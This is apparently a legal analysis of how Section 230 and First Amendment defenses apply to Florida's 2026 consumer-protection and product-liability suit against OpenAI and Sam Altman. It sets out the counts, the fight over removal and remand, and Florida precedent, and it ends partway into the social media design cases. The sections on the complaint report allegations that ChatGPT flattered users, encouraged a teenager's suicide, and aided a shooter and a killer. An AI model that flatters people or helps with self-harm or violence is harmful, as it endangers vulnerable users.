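# Section 230 and First Amendment defenses in Florida's suit against OpenAI

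## How Section 230 and the First Amendment work as defenses

On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in Highlands County. The complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide and left children addicted. Social media companies have long relied on two federal defenses, Section 230 and the First Amendment, in suits over harmful content. If either one covers text that a chatbot composes itself, OpenAI could defeat some of the state's ten counts without a trial.

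### The text of Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, and its title in the U.S. Code is *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Its central provision, subsection (c)(1), bars courts from treating any "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider".

An interactive computer service is, roughly, any system that gives many users access to a server, so the term covers nearly every website and app. The term "information content provider" matters more for chatbots. Subsection (f)(3) defines it as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information available online. Because of the words "in part", a single piece of text can have several providers.

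Congress wrote Section 230 with *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a 1995 New York trial court ruling, in mind. Defamation law generally holds a publisher who repeats a false accusation responsible along with the person who first made it. The court applied that rule to an online service because the service screened some offensive posts off its message boards. A company that screened nothing was safer, so the ruling gave companies a reason to stop moderating, which Section 230 removed.

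Subsection (e)(3) lets states enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under a state or local law that conflicts with it. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. It could reach every count in the Florida suit, since the state brings its claims only under Florida law and disclaims any federal ones. The provision has no exception for suits filed by an attorney general.

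Section 230's bar covers suits for court orders as well as money. Florida wants civil penalties and a court order that would, among other changes, stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suggested that Congress may have written "cause of action" to cover suits for such orders, because "liability" alone could mean only damages. The Florida District Court of Appeal had already held in *Medytox Solutions, Inc. v. Investorshub.com, Inc* (2014) that Section 230 protected a website from a suit for an order forcing it to remove a third party's statements.

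### The three-part test, applied to a Facebook post

Courts have turned the sentence in (c)(1) into a test with three elements. In the Georgia Court of Appeals' *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2020), the judges set them out in order:

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The plaintiff's claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. That information came from another information content provider.

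A defendant must meet all three parts of the test. Most courts use a version of it, according to the Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*, and they apply it claim by claim, so a plaintiff can lose some counts and keep others.

Suppose a Facebook user falsely writes that a named accountant stole money from her clients. The accountant asks Facebook to delete the post, Facebook refuses, and she sues the company for defamation.

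The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, considered very similar facts in *McCall v. Zotos* (2023). A customer bought a scarf through Amazon and posted a review calling it a fake Burberry, and the sellers sued both her and Amazon. Amazon met the first element because customers can buy products and read and post reviews on its site, and Facebook would meet it just as easily. On the second element, the sellers objected that Amazon would not take the review down. Deciding whether to publish or withdraw something is a publisher's traditional job, so their claim treated Amazon as a publisher, as the accountant's claim treats Facebook.

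The sellers focused on the third element. They argued that Amazon had helped develop the review by setting rules for customer feedback, citing the Ninth Circuit's 2008 ruling in *Roommates.com*. In that case, a housing website made subscribers choose from a menu of answers that included sexual orientation and used the answers to steer people away from listings. The court held the site partly responsible for the discriminatory content. The Eleventh Circuit found that Amazon had done nothing similar, because by the sellers' own account the customer had written the whole review. Facebook wins the accountant's suit for the same reason.

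If the accountant sues the author of the post, Section 230 does not protect him. He is a "user" of an interactive computer service, and her claim treats him as the speaker, but the defense fails at the third element because he wrote the post himself and it did not come from "another" provider. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) gives the same example and concludes that the person who wrote the post is responsible for it, and Meta, Facebook's owner, is not. The accountant still has to prove her case under ordinary defamation law and sue in a court with power over the author. The scarf sellers did not meet that last requirement. Their reviewer lived in Illinois and had not aimed her review at Florida readers, so the federal court in Florida dismissed her from the case on grounds unrelated to Section 230.

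If a Facebook employee added a sentence to the post saying that the accountant had done this before, Facebook would have created that sentence and could not use Section 230 as a defense for it. Services also do many things that fall between adding a sentence and merely hosting a post. Many courts decide whether Section 230 covers these by asking whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

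A ChatGPT reply has a more complicated origin than a Facebook post. OpenAI first trains a model on enormous collections of text, much of it by other people, adjusting the model's numerical settings, called parameters, until it predicts well what text should come next. Human trainers then correct and rate its answers, which changes the parameters again. When a user types a prompt, the model computes a reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the prompt, OpenAI's standing instructions and the pieces already produced. Early versions worked from training and the conversation alone. Later ones can also search the web, and their replies may quote, paraphrase or misstate the pages they retrieve. The state adds that a memory feature, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and left on by default, draws on a user's past conversations.

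Other people supplied much of the training text and may have supplied the web pages, the user supplied the prompt, and OpenAI built and tuned the system that combined them. The main Section 230 dispute over chatbots is whether the result is "another" provider's information. In a 2023 remark that Brown quotes, Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the statute, said it is not, though his opinion has no legal force.

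### The First Amendment in a civil suit

The First Amendment bars Congress from making laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and the Supreme Court has long applied it to the states too. How it works as a defense to a lawsuit is less obvious, particularly when one private party sues another and no legislature has banned the speech.

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment limits when a state court can award damages for speech, because the court exercises state power when it orders someone to pay. An Alabama jury had awarded $500,000 to a Montgomery city commissioner over a newspaper advertisement containing some factual errors. The justices reversed, holding that a public official suing for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Snyder v.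 Phelps* in 2011, the Court went beyond defamation and set aside a jury award for emotional distress against a church that had picketed near a Marine's funeral, because the picketers were speaking on matters of public concern in a public place.

In May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit over incorrect statements from ChatGPT. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the court found neither negligence nor actual malice, citing OpenAI's efforts to reduce false output, and found that no reasonable reader would have taken the statements as fact given the warnings. Because the ruling concerned fault and meaning in defamation, it offers little help to a company facing claims about a shooting or a suicide. OpenAI has now raised the First Amendment in such a case. A widow whose husband died in the Florida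 State University shooting has told a federal court that the company cannot use the amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

When OpenAI invokes the First Amendment, a judge has to decide whether the thing at issue is speech, and then whether the Constitution protects it. Scholars call these questions coverage and protection. The First Amendment doesn't cover a faulty ladder, so a state may regulate it with any rational justification. It does cover books, films, parades and some wordless acts, such as burning a flag in protest. Coverage by itself guarantees a defendant very little, since a blackmail note is made of words and its author can still go to prison. A ruling that chatbot output is speech would therefore not settle whether the Constitution protects it.

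*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2011, is a useful case because the justices went through every stage. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors. The Court held that video games are speech, since they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot much as books do. It then considered whether violent speech aimed at children falls into one of the historical categories that the Constitution leaves unprotected. The main ones are:

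- incitement, which means speech intended to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so
- true threats and face-to-face "fighting words"
- obscenity and sexual images of children
- defamation, within the limits set by *Sullivan* and later cases
- fraud
- speech integral to a crime, such as soliciting one

False or misleading commercial speech, meaning advertising and similar statements that propose a transaction, is also unprotected. The Supreme Court refused California's request to create a new unprotected category for violent material sold to children. It had said a year earlier that judges may not add categories simply because some speech seems to do more harm than good. There is also no general category for falsehood or dangerous advice. A plaintiff who argues that a chatbot's reply is unprotected must fit it into an existing category, and the imminence required for incitement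 is hard to show when the user acts days later.

A state can restrict protected speech if the restriction meets a demanding enough standard. Rules that single out speech for its subject or message face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. California failed both requirements because it could not show that the games harmed children and had left other violent entertainment alone. Intermediate scrutiny generally applies to rules that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its message. Under this test, the state needs an important interest and must avoid burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied it in 2025 when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, despite the objection that the law also burdened adults. A related version of intermediate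 scrutiny applies to restrictions on truthful advertising.

These levels of scrutiny fit statutes better than they fit damages suits. In *Sullivan* and *Snyder*, the justices applied rules about fault and public concern and never asked whether the state's tort law was the least restrictive means of achieving its goal. *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports that the state asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI in late September. OpenAI can also attack such an order as a prior restraint, to the extent that it would forbid speech in advance.

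### What a motion to dismiss decides

A defendant usually first raises both defenses in a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end all or part of a case because the complaint is legally insufficient even if every fact it alleges is true. The court hears no testimony at this stage. In federal court, the plaintiff must plead enough facts, not just conclusions, to make the claim "plausible on its face" (*M.H. v. Omegle.com LLC*, Eleventh Circuit, 2024). Florida's state courts instead require the plaintiff to plead the "ultimate facts" behind each claim, and the judge considers only the complaint and its attachments.

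A Section 230 defense can succeed at this stage when the complaint itself alleges facts that establish all three elements, as the scarf sellers' complaint did by alleging that the customer wrote the review. A chatbot company will find it harder to succeed this way if the complaint alleges that the company's own system composed the words. Quinn Emanuel expects that evidence about how companies design, train and deploy these systems will become decisive as the cases move toward trial.

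A court that denies such a motion has not found that the defendant did anything wrong, and often has not finally ruled on the defense either. The trial judge in the Meta litigation, where Florida's attorney general is also a plaintiff, expressed skepticism about some failure-to-warn claims but let them go ahead "for now", and was willing to reconsider Section 230 later. Meta appealed immediately, arguing that Section 230 gives it a right not to face trial. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in August 2026, holding that the statute provides a defense to liability, not immunity from suit. The digital rights group EFF calls this a mistake, citing the full court's statement in *Roommates.com* that Section 230 must also spare websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". A company that cannot appeal early must first pay for evidence-gathering and perhaps a trial. In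 Florida's courts, however, state appellate rules govern when a party may appeal mid-case.

### Which rulings a Florida judge must follow

The location of the suit affects which precedents count. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), so a Florida trial judge will apply both federal defenses. That judge must follow the United States Supreme Court on federal law, but the Court has offered little guidance on Section 230. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), it declined to decide how Section 230 applied.

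The judge must also follow the Florida Supreme Court, whose main Section 230 decision, *Doe v. America Online* (2001), concerned illegal postings by a third party. Appeals from Highlands County go to the Sixth District Court of Appeal, which is below the Supreme Court. If the Sixth District has not ruled on a point, the trial judge must follow a decision from another Florida district court of appeal.

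The 2011 decision of Florida's Third District Court of Appeal in *Giordano v. Romeo* shows how tightly *Doe* can bind the state's lower courts. A trial judge had ordered a website to take down a defamatory post, reasoning that Section 230 barred only damages, but later dissolved the order. The appeals judges intensely disliked the website's business practices but upheld its victory because they had to follow settled law, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2012). That law came from *Doe*, which relied on *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 ruling by a federal appeals court based in Virginia. Florida judges did not have to follow *Zeran* until the Florida Supreme Court adopted its reasoning.

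Lower federal court decisions do not bind a Florida judge, even on federal law and even when the federal court sits in Florida. They are persuasive authority, which carries weight if the reasoning is good. The Ninth Circuit treated a 2016 Tenth Circuit decision the same way when it agreed that Section 230 is not an immunity from suit. *McCall* is weaker still as precedent because the Eleventh Circuit marked it "do not publish", so it does not bind even that court's own later panels.

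A ruling is also authority only for what the judges decided. In *Omegle*, an eleven-year-old's parents sued a video-chat site over a stranger who had exploited her there, and the trial court found that all three elements of the Section 230 test were met. The parents did not seriously contest that finding on appeal, so the Eleventh Circuit expressly left it undecided and ruled on an exception for sex trafficking claims. OpenAI can cite the trial court's reasoning to a Florida judge, but it cannot say the Eleventh Circuit endorsed it.

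## Florida v. OpenAI: the complaint and the fight over which court hears it

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has 83 pages and 309 numbered paragraphs. It opens with a screenshot from ChatGPT's website describing the chatbot as "built with safety in mind", according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The first numbered paragraph consists only of the words "Not so" in reply to that claim.

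### The parties

The plaintiff is the Department of Legal Affairs, the part of the attorney general's office that enforces FDUTPA, Florida's main consumer protection statute. In his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Uthmeier called the case the first state-led suit against the company. The signature pages list lawyers from a private firm, Keller Postman, alongside the state's own.

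The state sued Altman and five OpenAI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, governs the other four and publishes the policies ChatGPT is supposed to follow. OpenAI Group PBC builds and markets ChatGPT, OpenAI OpCo runs the subscriptions, OpenAI Global is OpCo's direct parent, and OpenAI Holdings owns the core intellectual property. All five are Delaware companies based in San Francisco.

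Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable. It alleges that he decided which features went into production, and that in 2024 he overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. The state says OpenAI had moved the launch to the day before a Google release and spent one week on an evaluation that needed months. Another 31 paragraphs of the complaint cover Altman's business career and his brief removal as chief executive in November 2023, and take much of their detail from a *New Yorker* article. Little of that history concerns ChatGPT's effect on anyone in Florida, but the state uses it to argue that Altman knew about the risks and disregarded them, which matters for gross negligence and punitive damages.

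### What the allegations attack

Section 230 and the First Amendment may apply differently to an advertisement, a software setting and a sentence in a chat. It helps to separate the three because the complaint mixes them and most counts incorporate the same 171 paragraphs of facts.

Some allegations concern OpenAI's own advertising. The state quotes a LinkedIn post claiming that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and Altman's description of a 2025 model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It also describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and posts that promote it for managing health care. The state alleges that none of them disclosed that ChatGPT can be wrong. To counter these claims, it cites an international study in which AI chatbots got about 45% of questions about world events wrong or misrepresented the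 news, and several lawyers whom courts fined for citing cases that ChatGPT invented. It also alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the dangers of advanced AI and delivered 1% or 2%.

Other allegations concern features that operate across conversations on any subject:

- Memory. The state says that drawing on past chats lets ChatGPT simulate a personal connection and pulls people into longer use.
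- Flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy. The state cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no".
- Human-like manner. ChatGPT calls itself "I", imitates emotion and presents itself as a friend.
- No age check. The free version has none, and the paid version asks for an age without verifying it. Parental controls, which OpenAI added in September 2025, work only if the child's account is linked to a parent's.

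OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". This supports the state's claim that the model flattered users, but it does not show that OpenAI wanted it to. The post's title, "what happened and what we're doing about it", reads more like a report on a fault than a description of a planned feature. The state will need evidence from inside the company to prove that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter people so that they would keep talking.

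The data collection allegations are narrower. The state says OpenAI starts collecting personal data with a user's first message, before anyone has created an account or seen the terms of service, and by default uses conversations to improve ChatGPT. The state estimates that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use the chatbot. COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data from a child under 13. It applies if the service is directed to children or the company has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting data from a child. The state relies on actual knowledge, citing widespread reporting on how many children use chatbots. If the state is right about the law, OpenAI could violate it even when ChatGPT's replies are harmless.

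The complaint's longest and most disturbing passages concern things ChatGPT said. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 after long conversations with the chatbot, which the state says encouraged him and wrote his suicide note. Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine an anti-anxiety drug with the supplement kratom. ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school, that he had made a historic mathematical discovery and should buy a subscription to develop it. The state alleges that ChatGPT told the Florida State University gunman when the student union was busiest, an exchange also cited in a private suit by a victim's widow. It also allegedly gave advice on disposing of bodies in the 2026 killing of two University of South Florida graduate students.

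Many of the quoted replies come from other plaintiffs' complaints or from news stories, and the state did not obtain most of these conversations itself. Paragraph 8 limits the state's "personal knowledge" to the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else on "information and belief", the standard phrase for facts a party believes but cannot yet vouch for. The state also cites a study of addiction in teenagers, but that study drew on Reddit posts about companion chatbots, a category broader than ChatGPT. Another study, from the MIT Media Lab, found that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier after four weeks, though loneliness may also have led people to use it more. These weaknesses matter little on a motion to dismiss but could matter a great deal at trial.

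### The ten counts and the relief

| Count | Claim | Conduct at issue |
|---|---|---|
| I | FDUTPA: unfair practices | A list of nine design failings, plus failure to warn |
| II | FDUTPA: unconscionable practices | Nearly the same list, plus take-it-or-leave-it terms of use |
| III | FDUTPA: deceptive practices | Claims about safety, ability and testing; human-like language; missing warnings |
| IV | FDUTPA, by way of COPPA | Collecting data from children under 13 without notice to parents or their consent |
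| V | Negligence | Careless design, testing and warnings |
| VI | Gross negligence | Similar conduct, with conscious disregard for safety |
| VII | Strict liability: design defect | A design that is unreasonably dangerous |
| VIII | Strict liability: failure to warn | No adequate warning about self-harm, violence, addiction or cognitive decline |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | Claims that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers |
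| X | Public nuisance | Harm to the public from the conduct in the other nine counts |

Count IX names only the OpenAI companies. The other nine also name Altman.

Under FDUTPA, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. An unfair practice offends public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers. For unconscionable practices, the state uses a stricter definition from a Florida Supreme Court case about a car dealer's contracts. It requires both that the consumer had no meaningful choice and that the contract terms unreasonably favor the other side. ChatGPT's take-it-or-leave-it terms are relevant to the first requirement. For the second, the state points to misleading safety claims and missing safeguards, which are not contract terms.

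Count IV depends on a provision that makes it a FDUTPA violation to break another law against unfair or deceptive practices. The state says COPPA is such a law. It relies on COPPA to establish the violation and on Florida's statute for the right to sue and the penalties. The state adds in paragraph 234 that it is not using its separate power to enforce COPPA directly.

Florida would not have to prove carelessness on the two strict liability counts, because a seller can be liable for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. This gives the state a strong reason to call ChatGPT a product. The nuisance count alleges little conduct that the other nine counts do not, so if OpenAI defeats those nine, the state will have trouble explaining what the nuisance is.

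Florida seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of FDUTPA. Willfulness does not require actual knowledge, because the statute also covers a company that should have realized its practice was unfair or deceptive. The Florida Attorney General does not explain how to count violations. If a court counted one violation for each child under 13, the maximum penalty for 10,000 children would be $100 million. The state also wants damages, including triple and punitive damages, along with attorneys' fees and a jury trial.

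The state also asks for three permanent injunctions. The first would forbid the practices that violate FDUTPA or the nuisance statutes. The second would require OpenAI to follow COPPA's rules on notice, consent and security for data from children under 13. The third would forbid OpenAI to misrepresent ChatGPT's risks or fail to warn of them. On the nuisance count, the state seeks money to cover the cost of undoing the harm. In August 2026 New Mexico won a $567 million order of this kind against Meta, on top of a $375 million jury penalty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. That case involved another state's law and another kind of product, so it shows how large such awards can be but doesn't predict what Florida would win.

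### How the state uses "product" and "design"

A design claim blames harm on a product's features rather than on any particular message. If a judge accepts that Florida's case is about design, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the state is treating it as a publisher or punishing it for speech. The state's lawyers wrote the complaint with this in mind, but they could not avoid referring to what ChatGPT said.

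Paragraph 177 lists the ten unfair practices behind Count I, nine of which begin with "Designing, offering, and maintaining". Item (f) describes "features that promote compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use", and a jury could consider the memory setting under it without judging any single reply. Item (e) begins the same way but depends on the content of the replies, because it describes a product that makes available "harmful information such as tips on eating disorders, self-harm, and mass murder".

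The same thing happens in the design defect count. In paragraph 262, the state asserts only that ChatGPT is a "product" under Florida's strict liability laws, a legal conclusion that the judge does not have to accept as fact. Three paragraphs later, the state alleges that ChatGPT is defective because ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot "to proactively provide suggestions about self-harm or violence". A suggestion about self-harm is a reply from ChatGPT, but the same sentence also mentions cognitive decline and addiction in teenagers, which might result from heavy use regardless of what ChatGPT wrote.

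The state chose the word "proactively" carefully. To invoke Section 230, OpenAI could argue that a user who asks about violence supplied the content of the answer. The state therefore stresses what ChatGPT produced unprompted, saying in paragraph 88 that the chatbot "did not simply respond to Adam". This helps the state argue that the user did not create the text, but it also ties the claim more closely to that text.

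In paragraph 271, the state describes a safer design only vaguely, alleging that OpenAI could have built a chatbot "without the harm-causing features described in this Complaint". The next paragraph adds that the company could have listened to its scientists, tested more and kept its safety teams, which are decisions about management more than about the product. The details will matter later because a filter that blocks certain answers would require someone to evaluate what ChatGPT writes, and OpenAI could then object that the state wants to control content. A working age check would not require that evaluation.

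The counts are also in some tension over whether ChatGPT is a service or a product. COPPA covers websites and online services, so the state pleads in Count IV that OpenAI operates an "online service", but in Counts VII and VIII it pleads that ChatGPT is a product. Elsewhere it refers to "the services of their ChatGPT product". The two descriptions can coexist, since COPPA and product liability law use the words for different purposes and a plaintiff may plead alternative theories. OpenAI can still quote the state's "online service" description when arguing that it provides an interactive computer service, the first element of a Section 230 defense.

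### Removal to federal court

On July 2, 2026, OpenAI removed the case to federal court by filing a notice. The federal judge decides after removal whether the case belongs there. Out-of-state companies often rely on a rule that lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states. A state does not count as a citizen under that rule, so OpenAI had to show instead that Florida's suit arose under federal law.

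Section 230 and the First Amendment are both federal law, and OpenAI's case may well depend on them, but neither was enough for removal to federal court. Federal courts look for the federal question in the plaintiff's claim, not in the defendant's answer. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* in 1908. A couple sued a railroad for breach of contract after it stopped honoring their free lifetime passes. The railroad cited a new federal law against free passes, which the couple had already attacked in their complaint. Although the parties disagreed about little except that law, the Court held that the case did not belong in federal court because the law came in only as a defense.

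Florida's design defect claim works the same way. To win on Count VII, the state must prove under Florida law that ChatGPT is a product, that its design is defective and that the defect caused harm. Section 230 comes up only as OpenAI's defense.

OpenAI therefore relied on Count IV, in which the state itself had invoked a federal statute, COPPA. A federal court that has jurisdiction over one count can usually hear related state-law counts too, so Count IV could have brought the other nine into federal court. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI argued that the count arises under federal law despite its FDUTPA label, and that applying COPPA to "artificial intelligence research services" is a novel question.

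The state moved on July 10 to send the case back to state court, a step called remand. It said it "is not asserting a cause of action under COPPA", according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*. It also argued that the COPPA violations were only one of several theories under FDUTPA, alongside poor testing, missing warnings and false claims of reliability. In the motion, the state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case, as Mealey's reported in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). The state also asked for its costs and attorneys' fees.

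OpenAI's position was weak but not absurd. The Supreme Court allows a small number of state-law claims into federal court because they contain a federal issue. Under the test from its *Grable* and *Gunn* decisions, the claim must necessarily raise a federal issue that the parties actually dispute. The issue must also be substantial, meaning important to the federal system as a whole and not just to the parties, and hearing the claim in federal court must not upset the division of work between federal and state courts.

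Count IV came closest to meeting the first two conditions. Almost every paragraph follows COPPA's requirements, and the state's other FDUTPA theories appear mostly in other counts. The state's best reply was a sentence in paragraph 234 citing Florida's own policy of protecting children's data, which might support the count even without COPPA. The third condition was harder for OpenAI to meet. Whether COPPA covers chatbots at all is a general question that could affect many companies, but whether OpenAI actually knew it was collecting data from particular children depends on the evidence in this case.

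A federal court in New York had rejected similar arguments in 2025, in a state-law suit that New York's attorney general brought against an Allstate subsidiary over a data breach. The law firm Duane Morris' *New York State Court of Mind* (2025) reports that the judge found the federal interest in data privacy insufficient for federal jurisdiction. The companies had argued that complying with federal law protected them from the state claims, but the judge considered that question too dependent on the facts to guide later cases. They also argued that a federal financial privacy law preempted the suit, but the judge said that preemption is a defense and cannot give a federal court jurisdiction.

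Florida may have had a practical reason to avoid a direct COPPA claim. It had brought one against Meta in Florida federal court, and the judge overseeing the national Meta litigation ruled that COPPA suits must generally be filed where the defendant is located, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*. For Meta, that includes the Northern District of California. OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters is in the same district.

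### The remand, and two kinds of preemption

The parties finished their briefs on July 31, and by September 10 the Fort Pierce court had sent the case back to Highlands County. The judge ruled that the court lacks jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on a violation of federal law, and that complete preemption does not apply, according to Mealey's in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

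Florida's use of a federal standard therefore did not turn Count IV into a federal claim. Because the federal court lacked jurisdiction, it could not decide whether OpenAI violated COPPA or whether COPPA is the kind of law that FDUTPA lets the state rely on. Those questions returned to Florida state court with the rest of the case.

The second holding concerns complete preemption, which is a rule about which court hears a case, not a stronger version of the ordinary preemption defense. It applies where Congress has replaced state claims so thoroughly with a federal one that courts treat the plaintiff's claim as federal from the start, whatever the complaint calls it. The standard example is ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. A worker who sues a company health plan in state court for unpaid benefits may plead only breach of contract, but the plan can move the case to federal court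 because ERISA provides the only claim for those benefits. The Supreme Court has recognized very few statutes of this kind.

Ordinary preemption does not affect where a case is heard. The defendant accepts that the plaintiff has pleaded a state-law claim and argues that federal law defeats it. State judges regularly decide such arguments, as the Florida appeals court did in *Medytox*. Section 230's clause against inconsistent state liability works this way, and COPPA has a similar clause for state rules that conflict with its own.

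OpenAI can therefore argue to the Highlands County judge that Section 230 bars the design defect count, even though the same argument could not have kept the case in federal court in Fort Pierce. The state cannot respond that a federal judge has already rejected preemption, because that judge rejected only the kind that would have given the federal court jurisdiction.

Federal law generally bars appeals from a remand for lack of jurisdiction, so OpenAI had little chance of returning to federal court on the same grounds. By September 28, the state was filing in Highlands County again to request a temporary injunction, according to the News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026).

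## Doe v. America Online and the social media cases

Florida's leading decision on Section 230 is *Jane Doe v. America Online, Inc* (2001). The Florida Supreme Court considered whether a mother could sue America Online (AOL), then a dominant internet provider, because her son's abuser had used its chat rooms.

According to the complaint, Richard Lee Russell lured an eleven-year-old boy and two other minors into sexual acts in 1994, photographed and videotaped them, and then marketed the pictures and tapes in AOL chat rooms. The boy's mother did not allege that any image of her son passed through AOL, so her case against the company depended on Russell's messages offering the material.

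Doe sued AOL for negligence. She argued that AOL had broken Florida's criminal laws on computer pornography by letting Russell advertise, which would count as negligence in itself. She also accused AOL of ordinary negligence because it neither warned nor suspended Russell, even though people had complained to the company about him and its terms let it cut off a member without notice. The trial judge dismissed the claims against AOL under Section 230, and in March 2001 the Florida Supreme Court agreed by four votes to three.

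### Zeran and the distributor argument

The majority took nearly all of its reasoning from *Zeran*, the 1997 federal decision. Someone had posted fake ads on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing, making Kenneth Zeran look like the seller. Zeran told AOL that the ads were fake, but they stayed up or reappeared, and he sued.

Zeran's argument depended on an old distinction in defamation law between publishers and distributors. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for what it prints, but a distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that something it sold was defamatory. In 1991, a federal judge in New York had treated an online service as a distributor in *Cubby v. CompuServe*. Section 230 mentions only a "publisher or speaker", so Zeran argued that it left companies liable as distributors once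 someone had complained.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that decided *Zeran*, rejected this because it considered distributor liability a form of publisher liability. It reasoned that a company that fails to remove a defamatory statement is also publishing it. The Florida majority quoted this reasoning at length and applied it to Russell's advertisements. They wrote that the mother's real complaint was AOL's "negligent failure to control the content" of what users posted. They also adopted the trial court's point in *Zeran* that distributor liability would discourage the screening Congress wanted.

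Justice Lewis argued in dissent that Congress had meant to overturn *Stratton Oakmont* but not *Cubby*. He noted that subsection (c)(2), which protects good-faith screening, says that no service "shall be held liable", while the neighboring (c)(1) only bars treating a service as a publisher or speaker. He reasoned that Congress could have used the broader phrase in both places if it had wanted to end all liability for users' posts. He also thought the majority's result absurd, because a company that knew a customer was selling child pornography could do nothing and keep collecting his fees.

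The dissent has the stronger argument from the statute's wording, and Justice Clarence Thomas of the U.S. Supreme Court raised a similar objection to *Zeran* in 2020. But Thomas wrote only for himself, and a Florida trial judge has to follow the majority in *Doe*.

*Doe* matters for the state's allegations about what OpenAI and Altman knew. If a court treated a ChatGPT reply as someone else's information, then under *Doe* the state could not avoid Section 230 by proving that the company had ignored warnings.

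Florida's lower courts have sometimes described *Doe* more broadly than the decision warrants. In *Giordano v. Romeo*, the Third District wrote that the Florida Supreme Court had given online services "absolute immunity". The justices had answered a narrower question, whether Section 230 preempts a negligence claim against an internet provider "as a distributor of information", and nobody suggested that AOL had written Russell's advertisements.

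### Medytox and suits for injunctions

*Doe* involved a claim for damages. In *Medytox Solutions, Inc. v. Investorshub.com, Inc.* (2014), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal considered a suit that sought only a declaration and an injunction. InvestorsHub ran a forum with nearly 85 million posts about public companies. A user posted several statements that Medytox and two men considered defamatory, and the website removed two but refused to remove two others. The plaintiffs argued that *Doe* covered only suits for money.

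The judges disagreed because subsection (e)(3) bars inconsistent causes of action as well as liability, and they read "cause of action" to include suits for relief other than damages. An order to remove a post solely because it is defamatory treats the website as the post's publisher, so Section 230 bars the order just as it would bar damages. In 2024, a Florida appeals court quoted both *Doe* and *Medytox* as good law.

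A footnote in *Medytox* helps the state by limiting the holding, because it recognizes that Section 230 does not block a suit unrelated to a company's role as publisher or speaker. The judges' example was *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, a 2009 Ninth Circuit case in which Yahoo had promised a woman that it would remove nude photographs posted by her former boyfriend. Section 230 barred her negligence claim, but she could sue over the broken promise. The state can similarly argue that an order requiring OpenAI to get parental consent before collecting a child's data would enforce a duty unrelated to publishing.

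### Lemmon and the design claim

Because Section 230 barred claims over users' posts, plaintiffs began to sue over the apps themselves. Their model is the Ninth Circuit's 2021 decision in *Lemmon v. Snap*. Three young men died in Wisconsin when their car ran off the road at about 113 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displays the user's speed over a photo or video. Many users wrongly believed that Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. The parents of two of the men sued Snap, the app's maker, for negligent design.

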